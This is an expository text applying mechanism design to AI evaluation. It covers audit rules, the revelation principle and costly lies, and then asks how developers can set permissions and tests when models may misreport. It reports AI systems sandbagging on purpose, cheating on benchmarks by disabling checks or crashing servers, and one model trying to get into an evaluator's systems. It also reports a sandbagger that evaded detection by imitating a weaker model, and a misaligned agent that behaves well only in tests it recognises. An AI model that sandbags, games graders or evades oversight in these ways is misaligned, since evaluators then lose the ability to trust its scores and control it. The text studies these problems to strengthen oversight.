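The main theorem gives a fast method for finding nearly optimal audit rates. With n agents and m possible claims, the method takes a number of steps proportional to m² and comes within 2nε of the best achievable value, for any small ε the principal chooses. If the mix of agents is unknown and keeps changing, a learning version of the method falls short of the best fixed policy over T rounds by at most a constant multiple of nm√(T log m), so the average shortfall per round tends to zero as T grows. The best policy sometimes allows false claims. In one simulation where most agents deserve the highest payment, the principal does better by letting everyone claim it than by paying for enough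 audits to keep claims truthful.

A limited audit budget can also fail to deter lying when many agents lie at once. In the two-payment example, only half the population claims 2 when everyone is honest, so auditing just over a quarter of those claims means auditing about an eighth of the population. But if everyone claims 2, the same budget covers only about an eighth of the claims, and agents gain by lying. Das and colleagues show that the principal needs a budget for more than a quarter of the population to rule this out, even though she would use only about half of it if agents were honest. This matters for an evaluator who oversees thousands of copies of one model, because they may all start making the same false claim at once.

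In this model, unlike in Malik's, a higher penalty never hurts the principal, because the agents cannot conceal a lie. Das and colleagues leave imperfect audits as an open problem. In the example, audits that exposed only one false claim in five would deter nobody, even if the principal audited every claim.

### Grading competence with few checks

*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) models students who take an exam at home and report their own scores to a teacher, who can call some of them in for a supervised retake. The teacher's rule for checking and grading must make honesty each student's best choice whatever the others do. An honest student must never receive less than she deserves, and no grade may fall below −ξ. The teacher wants to check few students and to give grades close to their true competence, which lies between 0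 and 1.

The best rule has a cutoff, γ. Any student who claims γ or less receives γ without a check. A student who makes a higher claim t faces a check with probability

(t − γ) / (t + ξ),

and receives t unless the check exposes a lie, in which case she gets −ξ. With γ = 0.2 and ξ = 1, the teacher checks 40% of students who claim a perfect score. A false claim of 1 is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Every false claim above the cutoff is worth exactly γ, which even the weakest student gets for being honest. Meir and colleagues proved that no rule meeting their requirements can use fewer checks without giving less accurate grades. The rule itself does not depend on how competence is distributed.

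If competence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give these results:

| Cutoff γ | Average excess in grades | Checks if ξ = 0 | Checks if ξ = 1 | Checks if ξ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 31% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 48% | 19% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 15% | 7% | 1% |

Real distributions can be easier to handle. For example, with American SAT scores and no negative grades, checking 20% of students keeps the average excess below 5% of the grade.

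A developer could use such a rule when a model states what share of hidden tests its program will pass. She would run the tests on some of the programs and accept the model's figure for the rest. The theorem applies if the tests are deterministic and the model can work out their result.

A rule that penalizes any score below the claim does not apply if the model reports its general ability at a type of task. Its score will vary from one attempt to the next, so an honest model could fall short by chance and incur the penalty. Meir and colleagues offer a different rule for this case. The principal checks a claim t with probability t, awards ¼ + t if she doesn't check, and awards 2s − ¾ if a check produces a score of s. A model whose true average score is a then has an expected award of ¼ + 2at − t², which is highest when t = a.

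Honesty is again the best choice, but this rule needs more checks. With competence spread evenly, it checks half of all agents and overgrades them by 1/12 on average. With exact checks and the same maximum penalty, the cutoff rule would achieve that accuracy by checking about 11% of agents. Meir and colleagues have not shown that their rule for noisy checks is the best one. They conjecture that if checks are noisy and grades can't be negative, no rule does better than choosing at random between checking everyone and giving everyone full marks.

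## When rules that reward truthful reports exist

Meir and colleagues considered only grading rules under which every student does best by being honest. Their teacher loses nothing by this restriction, because students can claim any score as easily as their true one. In that case, a theorem called the revelation principle guarantees that whatever a principal can achieve with some rule, she can also achieve by asking agents for their private information under a rule that makes the truth their best answer.

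To prove this, suppose that under some rule, an agent of type t does best by sending the message m(t), which may be a lie. The principal can instead ask the agent for its type and promise to respond to the answer t as she would have responded to m(t). An honest agent then gets what it got before. An agent of type t that claims to be type u gets what m(u) would have got it under the old rule, where it did at least as well by sending m(t), so it gains nothing by lying.

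The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) credits the first version of the revelation principle to Gibbard in 1973 and the most general one to Roger Myerson. It explains that the principle let economists solve problems that had been practically intractable, because they could search only among rules that reward truthful reports and then translate the best one into a realistic institution.

The revelation principle is weaker with several agents, because a rule that makes truth-telling an equilibrium may also have an equilibrium in which the agents lie together. Whitmeyer (2026) proves in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* that the principle holds in every setting only if the principal assumes that the agents will settle on the equilibrium she likes best. In one example, two agents do equally well if both tell the truth or both lie. A rule with an extra message can rule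 out the lying, because agents do better by sending that message than by telling any lie, and better still by telling the truth once nobody lies. No rule under which agents report only their types can do this. But if the principal can use unlimited transfers, the agents' types are independent, and each agent's type affects only that agent's own payoff, a rule whose only equilibrium is truth-telling can bring her arbitrarily close to the same payoff.

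### Lies with a limited reach

The proof also assumes that every agent can send every message. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) dropped that assumption. Its example, as retold in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017), has three types of agent. Type A can pass as B and B can pass as C, but A cannot pass as C. All three want to win, but the principal wants only B and C to win.

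She can reward B and C but not A by rewarding only the claim "C", which C makes truthfully, B makes falsely and A can't make. No rule under which everyone reports truthfully can do this, because it would have to reward B for claiming "B", and A would then make that claim too. The proof fails here because it requires moving B's prize from the claim "C" to the claim "B", which A can also make.

The same thing happens whenever there is a limit to how much agents can exaggerate. Suppose coding agents have whole-number scores and can fake up to 10 extra points for free. A developer who wants to accept every agent with a true score of 60 or more and reject the rest has to set the pass mark at 70. An agent at 59 can reach only 69, and every agent from 60 to 69 has to fake in order to pass. This is a simple version of the raised standard in Perez-Richet and Skreta's emissions test.

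Green and Laffont found the condition under which the principle still holds. If A can imitate B and B can imitate C, then A must also be able to imitate C. The condition is met when agents can hide abilities but not invent them, since a strong agent can then pass as a middling one and both can pass as weak. The condition fails for the coding agents because an agent at 55 can pass as one at 65, and an agent at 65 can pass as one at 75, but an agent at 55 cannot pass as one at 75. Singh and Wittman (2001) suggested that the condition may be too restrictive for economic applications.

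Good rules are also hard to find when the principle fails. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that finding the best rule is then NP-hard, even if there are only two outcomes and all agents want the same one. No known method solves every large case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time.

Strausz recovers the principle by separating what an agent says from what it shows. The agent first states its type, which costs nothing, and the rule then specifies both the outcome and the evidence the agent must present. An agent that says "B" wins if it presents C's evidence. A could say "B" but could not produce that evidence. Every agent therefore tells the principal the truth, although B still shows everyone else evidence that it is C. *Score-based mechanisms* applies Myerson's version of the principle to costly misreporting.

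This version is less useful to a principal designing a test. Kephart (2017) points out in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* that it doesn't tell her which evidence each type should present, which was the hard part. The evidence could still mislead people who see nothing else, as a padded safety report could.

### Charging for the lie

Kephart's thesis, which extends a 2016 paper with Vincent Conitzer, covers lies that are possible but costly. In its opening example, a seller has a crate of produce that is fresh, decent or rotten, and a sale is worth 20 to her. She can use dyes and scents to make a decent crate look fresh for 10, a rotten one look decent for 10, or a rotten one look fresh for 30. The buyer wants the crate if it is fresh or decent.

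If the buyer accepts crates that look decent, the seller of a rotten one will spend 10 to gain 20. If he accepts only crates that look fresh, the seller of a decent crate will spend 10 on dye, but the seller of a rotten one won't spend the 30 needed to make it look fresh. Without transfers, the buyer gets what he wants only if sellers dye decent produce.

Here one long lie costs more than two short ones that lead to the same place. The triangle inequality rules this out. If c(a, b) is the cost to type a of passing as type b, it requires that

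c(a, x) ≤ c(a, b) + c(b, x)

for all types a, b and x. Kephart proves that if this holds and the principal can use transfers, she can replace any rule that induces lying with an honest one that leaves every agent equally well off.

Suppose that under the old rule type b passes as x and receives a payment T. Under the new rule, b shows its true type, gets the same decision and receives T − c(b, x). It is no worse off, because the payment falls only by the cost of the lie it no longer tells. If type a now passes as b, it receives T − c(b, x) and spends c(a, b). Under the old rule, a could have passed as x and received the same decision, with T − c(a, x) left after the cost of lying. This was at least as good for a as passing as b is now, because the triangle inequality gives c(a, x) ≤ c(a, b) + c(b, x). Passing as x was no better for a than its choice under the old rule, and a now gets the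 same result as that choice by showing its true type, so it gains nothing by passing as b.

The earlier agent who was paid 6 for an honest score instead of 10 for an inflated one is an example. *Screening Under Fixed Cost of Misrepresentation* (Severinov and Tam, 2019) applies the same argument to a firm whose customers incur a fixed cost for any lie about how much they value its product. Whenever a rule leads some customers to lie, the firm can let them be honest and raise their price by the cost of lying. The customers are no worse off, and the firm collects the amount they would have lost by lying.

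If the triangle inequality fails, even transfers may not be enough. Suppose the sale is worth 12 to the seller of a decent crate and 28 to the seller of a rotten one. Accepting only crates that look fresh still works, because faking freshness costs the first seller 10 and the second 30, so only the first will do it. To accept honest decent crates instead, the buyer would need a fee that the first seller will pay and the second won't. But the first will pay at most 12, while the second will pay up to 18, because the sale is worth 28 and making a rotten crate look decent costs 10. Paying sellers to admit that their produce is rotten doesn't help, because the seller of a decent crate can make it look rotten for free and collect the same payment.

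Such a payment does work if no other type can claim it. In Green and Laffont's example, every type values winning 5 more than losing, and neither B nor C can pass as A. The principal can therefore let honest Bs win and pay each A 5 to admit that it is an A. But she pays nothing under the rule that makes B lie.

Another approach is to ask more than once. *Mechanism Design and Communication Costs* (Deneckere and Severinov, 2001) assumes that each false statement has a separate cost. If a lie would gain the agent 1 and each false statement costs 0.3, asking for four statements makes the lie cost 1.2. If the number of types is finite and every lie has a cost, the principal can use this method to make honesty the agent's best choice under any decision rule, without transfers. This might work on an AI system trained to be averse to lying, if the aversion applied separately to each lie. It would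 not work on an agent that has written a script to alter its logs, because altering a fourth log takes almost no extra effort.

Without transfers or repeated questions, the principal cannot take back what b saves by being honest. The prize that b used to get through a costly lie now goes to whoever shows b's true appearance, which a may be able to imitate at low cost. Kephart shows that the principle then holds in general only if, whenever b can pass as x at a finite cost, passing as b costs every other type at least as much as passing as x.

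If every type can imitate every other at a finite cost, a truthful rule is sure to be optimal for all preferences and goals only if all of an agent's lies cost it the same. Copying from an answer file comes close to meeting this condition. When larger lies cost more, the best rule makes agents falsify for some preferences and goals. In Perez-Richet and Skreta's model, falsification costs satisfy the triangle inequality, but the regulator can't charge manufacturers for honest approval, so the best test makes some compliant manufacturers cheat.

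### Which AI decisions come with transfers

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) examines rules that approve or reject an agent based on its own report. Agents inflate their reports under these rules. An equivalent rule can get truthful reports, but only if it charges the agent on approval. Without that charge, agents report truthfully only under rules that ignore their reports and so screen nobody. The principal can often reach the same decisions by allowing for the inflation, so she loses truthful reports but not necessarily good decisions.

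A release decision about an AI system usually doesn't involve transfers. The developer can approve the system, reject it or restrict its use, but she can't charge it a fee. Restricting its use doesn't count as a transfer, because it changes the decision itself. If the agent is instead the company that built the system, a regulator could charge a fee for approval, much as the insurer in Chen's model charges companies for risky actions.

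Training offers more scope for transfers, because a developer can keep a program that an agent has written and still lower the agent's reward. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) add that she can make such rewards as large as she likes without spending money.

The principal would still have to know how much to charge. If the charge is more than the agent would have spent on falsifying, the agent will go back to falsifying. If it is too low, a worse agent may profit by imitating the honest one. A training reward can also offset what a system expects to gain from being released only if the system trades one off against the other.

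### Honesty and obedience together

Bergemann and colleagues set out a general framework for an AI agent whose preferences and abilities are both unknown. The agent's type includes the actions it can take, its payoff from them, its beliefs about the state of the world and the quality of the information it will receive. The agent first makes a report, which may be a test score, an interview or a track record. The principal then recommends a plan, and the agent receives its private information and acts. The agent gets its own payoff from the action plus a reward set by the principal. The principal can prohibit an action by setting its reward to minus infinity.

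They assume that an agent can withhold a certificate of ability but can't counterfeit one. They also assume that if A can pass as B and B can pass as C, then A can pass as C. This second assumption is Green and Laffont's condition, so the revelation principle holds even without transfers. The first assumption suits a system that deliberately does badly on a test, which one of their models covers. It suits the coding agents in Ghosh's experiments less well, because a hard-coded pass is a counterfeit certificate. The framework doesn't include agents that can fake such a pass at a cost.

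Because the agent acts after it reports, the principal has to make it both honest and obedient, and checking these separately is not enough. Suppose a strong system is able to delete records and a weak one isn't. The principal penalises deletion by systems that report being strong and doesn't bother to check the others. A strong system might then face these payoffs:

| Report | Leaves the records alone | Deletes the records |
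|---|---|---|
| Strong (true) | 3 | 1 |
| Weak (false) | 2 | 5 |

Neither lying nor disobeying benefits the system on its own, but a system that lies and then disobeys gets a payoff of 5, which Bergemann and colleagues call a double deviation. The remedy here is to prohibit any system that reports being weak from deleting the records. The principal loses nothing by this, because a system that really is weak could not delete them anyway.

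They also work out what behaviour the principal can produce with rewards when it sees the action but not the state. Suppose a coding agent learns whether a fault is in a program's parser or its database, and the principal wants it to patch the right one. Patching the database is worth 3 more to the agent than patching the parser when the fault is in the parser, and 5 more when the fault is in the database. A bonus of 4 for patching the parser then gets the right patch both times. If the 3 and the 5 were reversed, the bonus would have to be at least 5 to get the right patch when the fault is in the parser and at most 3 when it is in the database, so no bonus would work in both cases.

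A reward can overcome a strong bias, but not one that varies with the facts in the wrong direction. The general condition is that, for every loop of cases, giving each case the action meant for the next would not raise the agent's total payoff before rewards. A computer can quickly check whether suitable rewards exist for a given plan, but finding the best plan is harder.

A similar condition applies to reports, but only to loops in which each type can pass as the next. If a strong system can pass as a weak one but a weak system can't pass as a strong one, there is no loop, and a large enough reward will make the strong system report its strength. Two systems with the same abilities but different aims can each pass as the other, so even unlimited rewards may not make them reveal their aims.

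### What the principal can measure

How much the principal can achieve depends on how well she measures the agent's action and the state of the world. The table below, simplified from one by Bergemann and colleagues, shows the possibilities. It assumes that she can use any rewards and prohibitions.

| | State not measured | State measured coarsely | State measured exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action not measured** | Nothing | Rewards can elicit what the agent knows about the state | The same, but still not its preferences or abilities |
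| **Action measured coarsely** | Rewards separate only those actions that the measure can tell apart | Rewards depend on both rough measures | Rewards for rough classes of action can vary with the state |
| **Action measured exactly** | Rewards can target any action but are the same in every state | Rewards can target any action and vary with a rough measure of the state | Rewards can target every combination of action and state, which gives the first-best |

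Their strongest results for a principal who can't measure the state assume that she observes the action exactly. One comes from the model of systems that hide their abilities, in which testing sometimes does as well as full knowledge of the system. Another comes from a model in which a weak monitor gets a stronger system to take the principal's favourite action.

Exact measurement is realistic for some actions. Software can record every attempt to open a file, use an account or send a message, and can block those the principal has prohibited, such as a coding agent's attempts to edit the test file. But the agent must be allowed to edit the program it is repairing, and a log of those edits is not enough to distinguish a real fix from a special case written to satisfy the test. If the evaluator sees only that the agent changed the program and the tests passed, she has measured the action coarsely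 and will reward the special case and the real fix equally.

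## Capable systems that pretend to be less capable

A log shows what an agent did during a test, but not what it could have done. A system that can solve every problem can get half of them wrong on purpose, but a system that can solve only half cannot choose to get the rest right. A system can therefore misreport its ability by sandbagging, or deliberately performing below that ability in an evaluation, but it normally cannot misreport it by performing above it.

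*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an early experiment that shows why a system might pretend to be less capable. Researchers gave an AI model the goal of advancing mathematical research, then told it that nobody would deploy it if it got more than half of its test questions right. It scored lower than it did without that rule, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Bergemann and colleagues use a small theoretical model to work out which rules would give a system no reason to hold back.

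### Permissions that depend on a test

In their example, a system with capability c can take any action up to c, where c is at most 1. Once deployed, it learns the state of the world, θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The developer wants the action to equal θ and loses the square of any difference. The system prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. For example, if the action is an amount to spend on a repair, the system always prefers to spend b more than the developer does.

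The developer can't observe θ, but she can cap the action, as with a spending limit. She knows how bias varies with capability but not how capable this system is, so she tests it and sets the cap according to its score.

If she knew c, the ideal cap would be the smaller of c and 1 − b, because a cap works best when it equals the average of the states in which it binds. For example, with a bias of 0.3, a cap of 0.7 binds whenever θ is above 0.4, and those states average 0.7. A system whose capability is already below 1 − b needs no further restriction.

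A strong system can get the cap meant for any weaker one by deliberately failing part of the test. It will therefore be honest only if caps never tighten as measured capability rises. This condition is also sufficient, because a system can't score above its true capability.

The table shows the ideal caps when bias rises with capability (b = 0.4c − 0.1) and when it falls (b = 0.5 − 0.4c).

| Capability c | Rising bias | Ideal cap | Falling bias | Ideal cap |
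|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

If bias falls as capability rises, more capable systems get looser caps, so no system gains by underperforming. The developer then achieves the first-best for a principal who can only set caps, doing as well as if she knew every system's capability and bias.

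When bias rises with capability, the ideal cap peaks at about 0.79, for a system with a capability of about 0.79. A system with a capability of 1 would get a cap of 0.70 if it is honest and 0.78 if it scores 0.8. If the developer announced the ideal caps, every system with a capability above 0.79 would aim to score 0.79, and she would in effect have set a single cap of 0.79. She does better by ignoring the evaluation and choosing the common cap herself. If capability is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the best common cap is about 0.75, which is too tight for a system at 0.8 and too loose for one at 1. Bergemann and colleagues prove that if bias never falls as capability rises, no schedule of caps based on the test can beat the best common cap.

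They also consider a case in which systems of middling capability are the most biased. The best rule then sets one cap for the middling systems and loosens it only for systems that prove to be very capable. In their numerical example, bias is 0.08 at capabilities of 0.5 and 1 but 0.48 at 0.75. With capability again spread evenly, systems with capabilities between about 0.57 and 0.84 all get a cap of about 0.57, and the cap then rises to 0.92 at a capability of 1.

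How much sandbagging harms the developer depends on how sharply bias changes with capability. In the rising-bias example, it raises her loss very little. Her average loss from a system with a capability of 1 is 0.054 under its ideal cap, 0.055 under the common cap, 0.056 if it sandbags to get the 0.79 cap, and 0.072 with no cap. Sandbagging does more harm if half of all systems have a capability of 0.8 and no bias, and half have a capability of 1 and a bias of 0.5. The ideal caps are then 0.8 and 0.5, respectively. Her average loss is 0.043 if she can enforce them, 0.054 with the best common cap, and 0.061 if she announces the ideal caps and the strong systems sandbag.

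### Stricter conditions for higher scores

Bergemann and colleagues quote policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI under which a model that reaches a higher level of capability must meet stricter requirements before release. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released one model in two forms because of its capabilities. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacked those safeguards but was available only to a few trusted partners.

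Tightening the conditions for stronger systems makes sense if they are more dangerous, but it also gives a system that wants to act freely a reason to score badly. The model implies that a low score is weak evidence of safety when the system can choose its score and prefers the consequences of a low one. It does not imply that developers should relax their rules for strong systems.

Real systems may or may not have that preference. A system might understand how its score affects what happens to it later. Bergemann and colleagues add that selection could produce similar behaviour without that understanding, if developers keep retraining or removing the models they catch and leave the others alone. Some of the stricter conditions may give a system nothing to avoid, since better protection against theft of the model, for example, need not restrict what the model does. The company that built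 the system has a stake in nearly all of these conditions, however, and it can lower a score by not trying hard to bring out the model's abilities.

A developer who can use rewards as well as caps could reward the system for proving its full ability. In the rising-bias example, a cap of 0.79 instead of 0.70 is worth about 0.027 to the system with a capability of 1, so a reward of at least that much would keep it honest. No weaker system could claim the reward. If the system would not trade later permissions for reward, the developer has to make it harder for the system to hide what it can do.

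### Looking for models that hold back

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that even openly available models several generations behind the leading ones could sandbag subtly when prompted. It also used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for models that sandbagged without being told to, and found none whose written reasoning mentioned an intention to underperform. AISI acknowledges that models could be sandbagging in ways its monitor can't detect.

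*Overview*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, mentions one apparent case in which the model deliberately did worse to look less suspicious. Anthropic's monitoring of the later Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging.

Neuropsychologists test whether patients are faking impairment by checking for scores below chance, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tries this on language models. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right. A score of 12 would be about three standard deviations lower, most likely because the person knew the answers and avoided them. But small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so the test would miss them. A more capable system could also defeat the test by answering at random.

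In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well evaluators could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which were "password-locked" to sandbag, doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers confirm that the ability was there. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers without retraining any models. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models.

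The sandbagger that escaped detection had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, and its transcripts contained nothing suspicious. One of the honest models was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, to make it look larger. The second team expected a model of that size to perform better and mistook its ordinary failures for deliberate ones. Classifiers trained to recognise deception in a model's internal activity flagged the missed sandbagger, but they also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, so the team didn't rely on them.

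### Training the ability back out

Retraining worked better. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the second team trained each model on a single correct solution to a task that model was failing. This exposed the sandbagger the team had missed, although the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Later analysis found that the same method would also have revealed the other sandbagger's hidden ability on a hacking task that the team didn't have time to set up for training.

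Taylor and colleagues found the method more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Two honest models improved by 10 percentage points on some tasks, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. On the hacking task, training would have raised the sandbagger's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. False alarms about honest models may not matter much to a developer who sets permissions by capability, since she needs to know what the system can do, not whether it was hiding that ability.

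However, the training has to use the right task. Training on other tasks did not reliably expose a model that sandbagged selectively, and training models not to refuse requests had no effect on models that sandbagged. The developer also needs a correct solution to train on, which may be hard to get for tasks at the limit of what anyone can do.

Reinforcement learning does not need such a solution, because it rewards the model's own successful attempts, but it has nothing to reward if the model never succeeds. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid the behaviour that would earn a reward, and some of them kept their abilities hidden throughout reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on examples of good performance quickly recovered the abilities. The researchers also found that leading models could reason explicitly about holding back when given enough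 information about their training, but were mostly not inclined to act on that reasoning.

Even fine-tuning on examples does not always work. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced password locks to study when it is enough, and later studies of locked models disagree. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares several methods on two locked versions of a small Mistral model:

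| Method | Accuracy, base version | Accuracy, instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random noise to the model | 16% | 16% |
| Fine-tuning all of its weights | 28% | 18% |
| Fine-tuning a small added set of weights | 39% | 21% |
| Altering selected attention heads (the new method) | 52% | 52% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% |

Here, a few examples in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning, whereas in Taylor and colleagues' contest, prompting mostly misled the evaluators. The fine-tuning results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 4 to 17 points. The method in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), which intervenes inside the model without retraining it, recovered 99% and 94% of the hidden performance of two locked Mistral models, but only 44% for a Gemma model.

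An evaluator should therefore try several methods and treat the best genuine result as a lower limit on what the system can do, because the system may fail tasks it is capable of. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than systems that sandbag for their own reasons. Good results on locked models are thus weaker evidence that a method would work on a system that resists it.

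### Passing without the ability

A pass sets a lower limit on a system's capability only if the system can't fake it. CAISI, the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, has documented several ways agents fake passes. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and its implementation, in a way that invalidates the measurement. It distinguishes solution contamination, where the agent finds the solution somewhere the evaluator didn't intend, from grader gaming, where the agent satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task.

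The figures below come from an AI tool's search of CAISI's old test logs, followed by human review. They are lower bounds, since the tool may have missed cases.

| Test | What the agent did | Share of logs with a successful cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
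| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in order to pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a flaw that would trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent the server an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding. The grader recorded a success, although this attack took a different skill from the one the test was meant to measure.

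Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI found that every model it checked had tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded. Some agents edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but the scoring system restored the files before grading. Simple protections like this partly explain the low rates. By contrast, according to NIST, the evaluation company Scale AI found that models' performance fell by about 15% when it blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks and their answers.

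A few successful cheats can change an estimate a great deal when they fall on the hardest tasks. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are an extreme case, because they depended heavily on how METR counted cheating.

Cheating also provides some evidence about motives. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat on tests of offensive hacking. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% to 14.1% of 475 runs per model. When a setup error made a task impossible, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

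High scores on hacking tests tend to bring stricter conditions, so a system that wanted fewer restrictions should have tried to fail, but these models broke rules to pass. They seem to have been pursuing the immediate task more than their later permissions. This fits AISI's earlier search, which found no sandbagging. The evidence is lopsided, though, because a monitor can spot an attempted break-in more easily than a deliberately wrong answer.

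It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. NIST cites *ImpossibleBench*, in which they generally did. AISI saw no clear trend and attributes the differences between models largely to how developers trained them. AISI adds that even if the rate of cheating stays constant, cheating by more capable models may do more damage.

### Caps when ability can be faked at a cost

Suppose a system can appear more capable than it is, at a cost of γ per unit of capability faked. With falling bias, the ideal caps loosen as the score rises, which guaranteed honesty when systems could not exaggerate their capability. Now a system with a capability of 0.9 might fake a score of 1 to raise its cap from 0.86 to 0.90. A system at 0.8 would gain nothing from faking a higher score, because its own ability already limits it to 0.8. Only systems above about 0.83 would benefit from a looser cap.

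Honesty now requires that caps never tighten as the score rises, and also that they do not loosen too quickly. For a system at its ideal cap, each extra unit of cap is worth (2b)². Since the ideal caps rise by 0.4 for each unit of capability, a small exaggeration doesn't pay if

0.4 × (2b)² ≤ γ.

This is the earlier limit on how steeply a reward can rise, applied to permissions instead of pay. The temptation is greatest just above 0.83, where the bias is about 0.17, so a γ of about 0.044 is enough to keep every system honest. Systems don't benefit from larger exaggerations either, because each further loosening of the cap is worth less to them.

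If γ is lower, the developer can make the caps rise more slowly or accept some faking. Since she has no transfers in this example, the best rule may involve faking, as it did in the emissions test. If the system loses nothing by faking in either direction, she learns nothing from the score and again needs a common cap, which is about 0.87 if capability is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Faking can't change a common cap because the cap doesn't depend on the score.

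Rewarding systems for proving their capability is a weaker remedy for sandbagging when they can fake the proof. With rising bias, the developer could offer a reward of 0.027 for proving a capability of 1. A system at 0.8 that faked this proof would lose only about 0.018 from the tighter cap of 0.70, leaving it a net gain of about 0.009. It would therefore fake the proof unless doing so reduced its payoff by at least that much.

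The example probably understates the harm from faked ability, because it assumes that a system can't use permissions beyond its competence. A coding agent that has faked its way through a test of database repair can still run commands on a live database, and its lack of skill makes that more dangerous. For permissions like this, the developer has to worry about systems that exaggerate their ability as well as those that hide it.

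## Tests the agent cannot tell from real use

A system that hides its ability has to recognise when it is being tested, just as a defeat device has to recognise an emissions test. An evaluator can try to prevent this by making her test look like real use. She then becomes the party who falsifies a signal and bears the cost of doing it well.

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, model a principal who has to decide whether to release an AI agent. The agent is either aligned, meaning that it wants what she wants, or misaligned, meaning that it prefers the opposite. After release it takes either a good action or a bad one, with these payoffs:

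| Outcome | Principal | Aligned agent | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release, then good action | G | G | −1 |
| Release, then bad action | −1 | −1 | R |

G is what the principal gains from a good action, relative to the harm a bad one does her. R is what a misaligned agent gains from a bad action, relative to what it loses from a good one. The principal can't pay or punish the agent or limit what it does after release. She can only test it beforehand. Each test offers the agent the same choice between a good and a bad action but has no consequences of its own.

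Suppose an agent can tell when it is being tested and cares only about what happens after release. If it is misaligned, it behaves well in every test, because it loses nothing by doing so, and misbehaves after release. An aligned agent passes too, so the principal learns nothing from a pass, however many tests she runs. A misaligned agent that instead pursues the task in front of it, as the models that cheated on AISI's hacking tests seemed to, can still reveal its misalignment in a test it recognizes.

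### One choice for every occasion

Suppose the agent can't tell a test from real use or remember whether it has faced the choice before. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. No employer could arrange it with an employee, but a developer can run many copies of a system from the same starting state. Because every occasion looks the same to the agent, it can choose only a single probability p of behaving well, which applies in both tests and real use.

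Suppose the principal runs N tests and releases the agent only if it passes every one. A misaligned agent that always behaves well wins release but then behaves well there too, for a payoff of −1. One that always misbehaves never wins release and gets 0. It can do better than either by randomising. It then passes all the tests with probability pᴺ and expects R(1 − p) − p after release, so it maximises

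pᴺ × (R − (R + 1)p),

which is largest when

p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

If R is 1 and there is one test, the agent behaves well, and so passes, 25% of the time. With five tests it behaves well 42% of the time, but it passes all five only about 1.3% of the time. If the principal started out believing there was a 50% chance that the agent was misaligned, five passes would lower that to about 1.2%.

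Chen and colleagues call this the screening effect. They prove that more tests always strengthen the effect under this rule, even though a misaligned agent also behaves better when there are more tests. Screening out a misaligned agent can take many more tests if it has more to gain from misbehaving. When R is 9, a misaligned agent passes five tests 24% of the time and twenty tests 4.6% of the time.

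The tests also discipline the agent after they end. When R is 1, a misaligned agent that passes five tests still behaves well 42% of the time in real use, because it cannot tell that the tests are over.

### Keeping a misaligned agent out or making use of it

A misaligned agent wants release only if it will behave well at most R/(R + 1) of the time. The principal wants to release an agent she knows to be misaligned only if it will behave well at least 1/(G + 1) of the time. There is no rate of good behaviour from which both gain if

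R ≤ 1/G.

In that case, the best outcome the principal can achieve is to screen out every misaligned agent. If she releases an agent only after a perfect record, she can get as close to that outcome as she likes by running enough tests.

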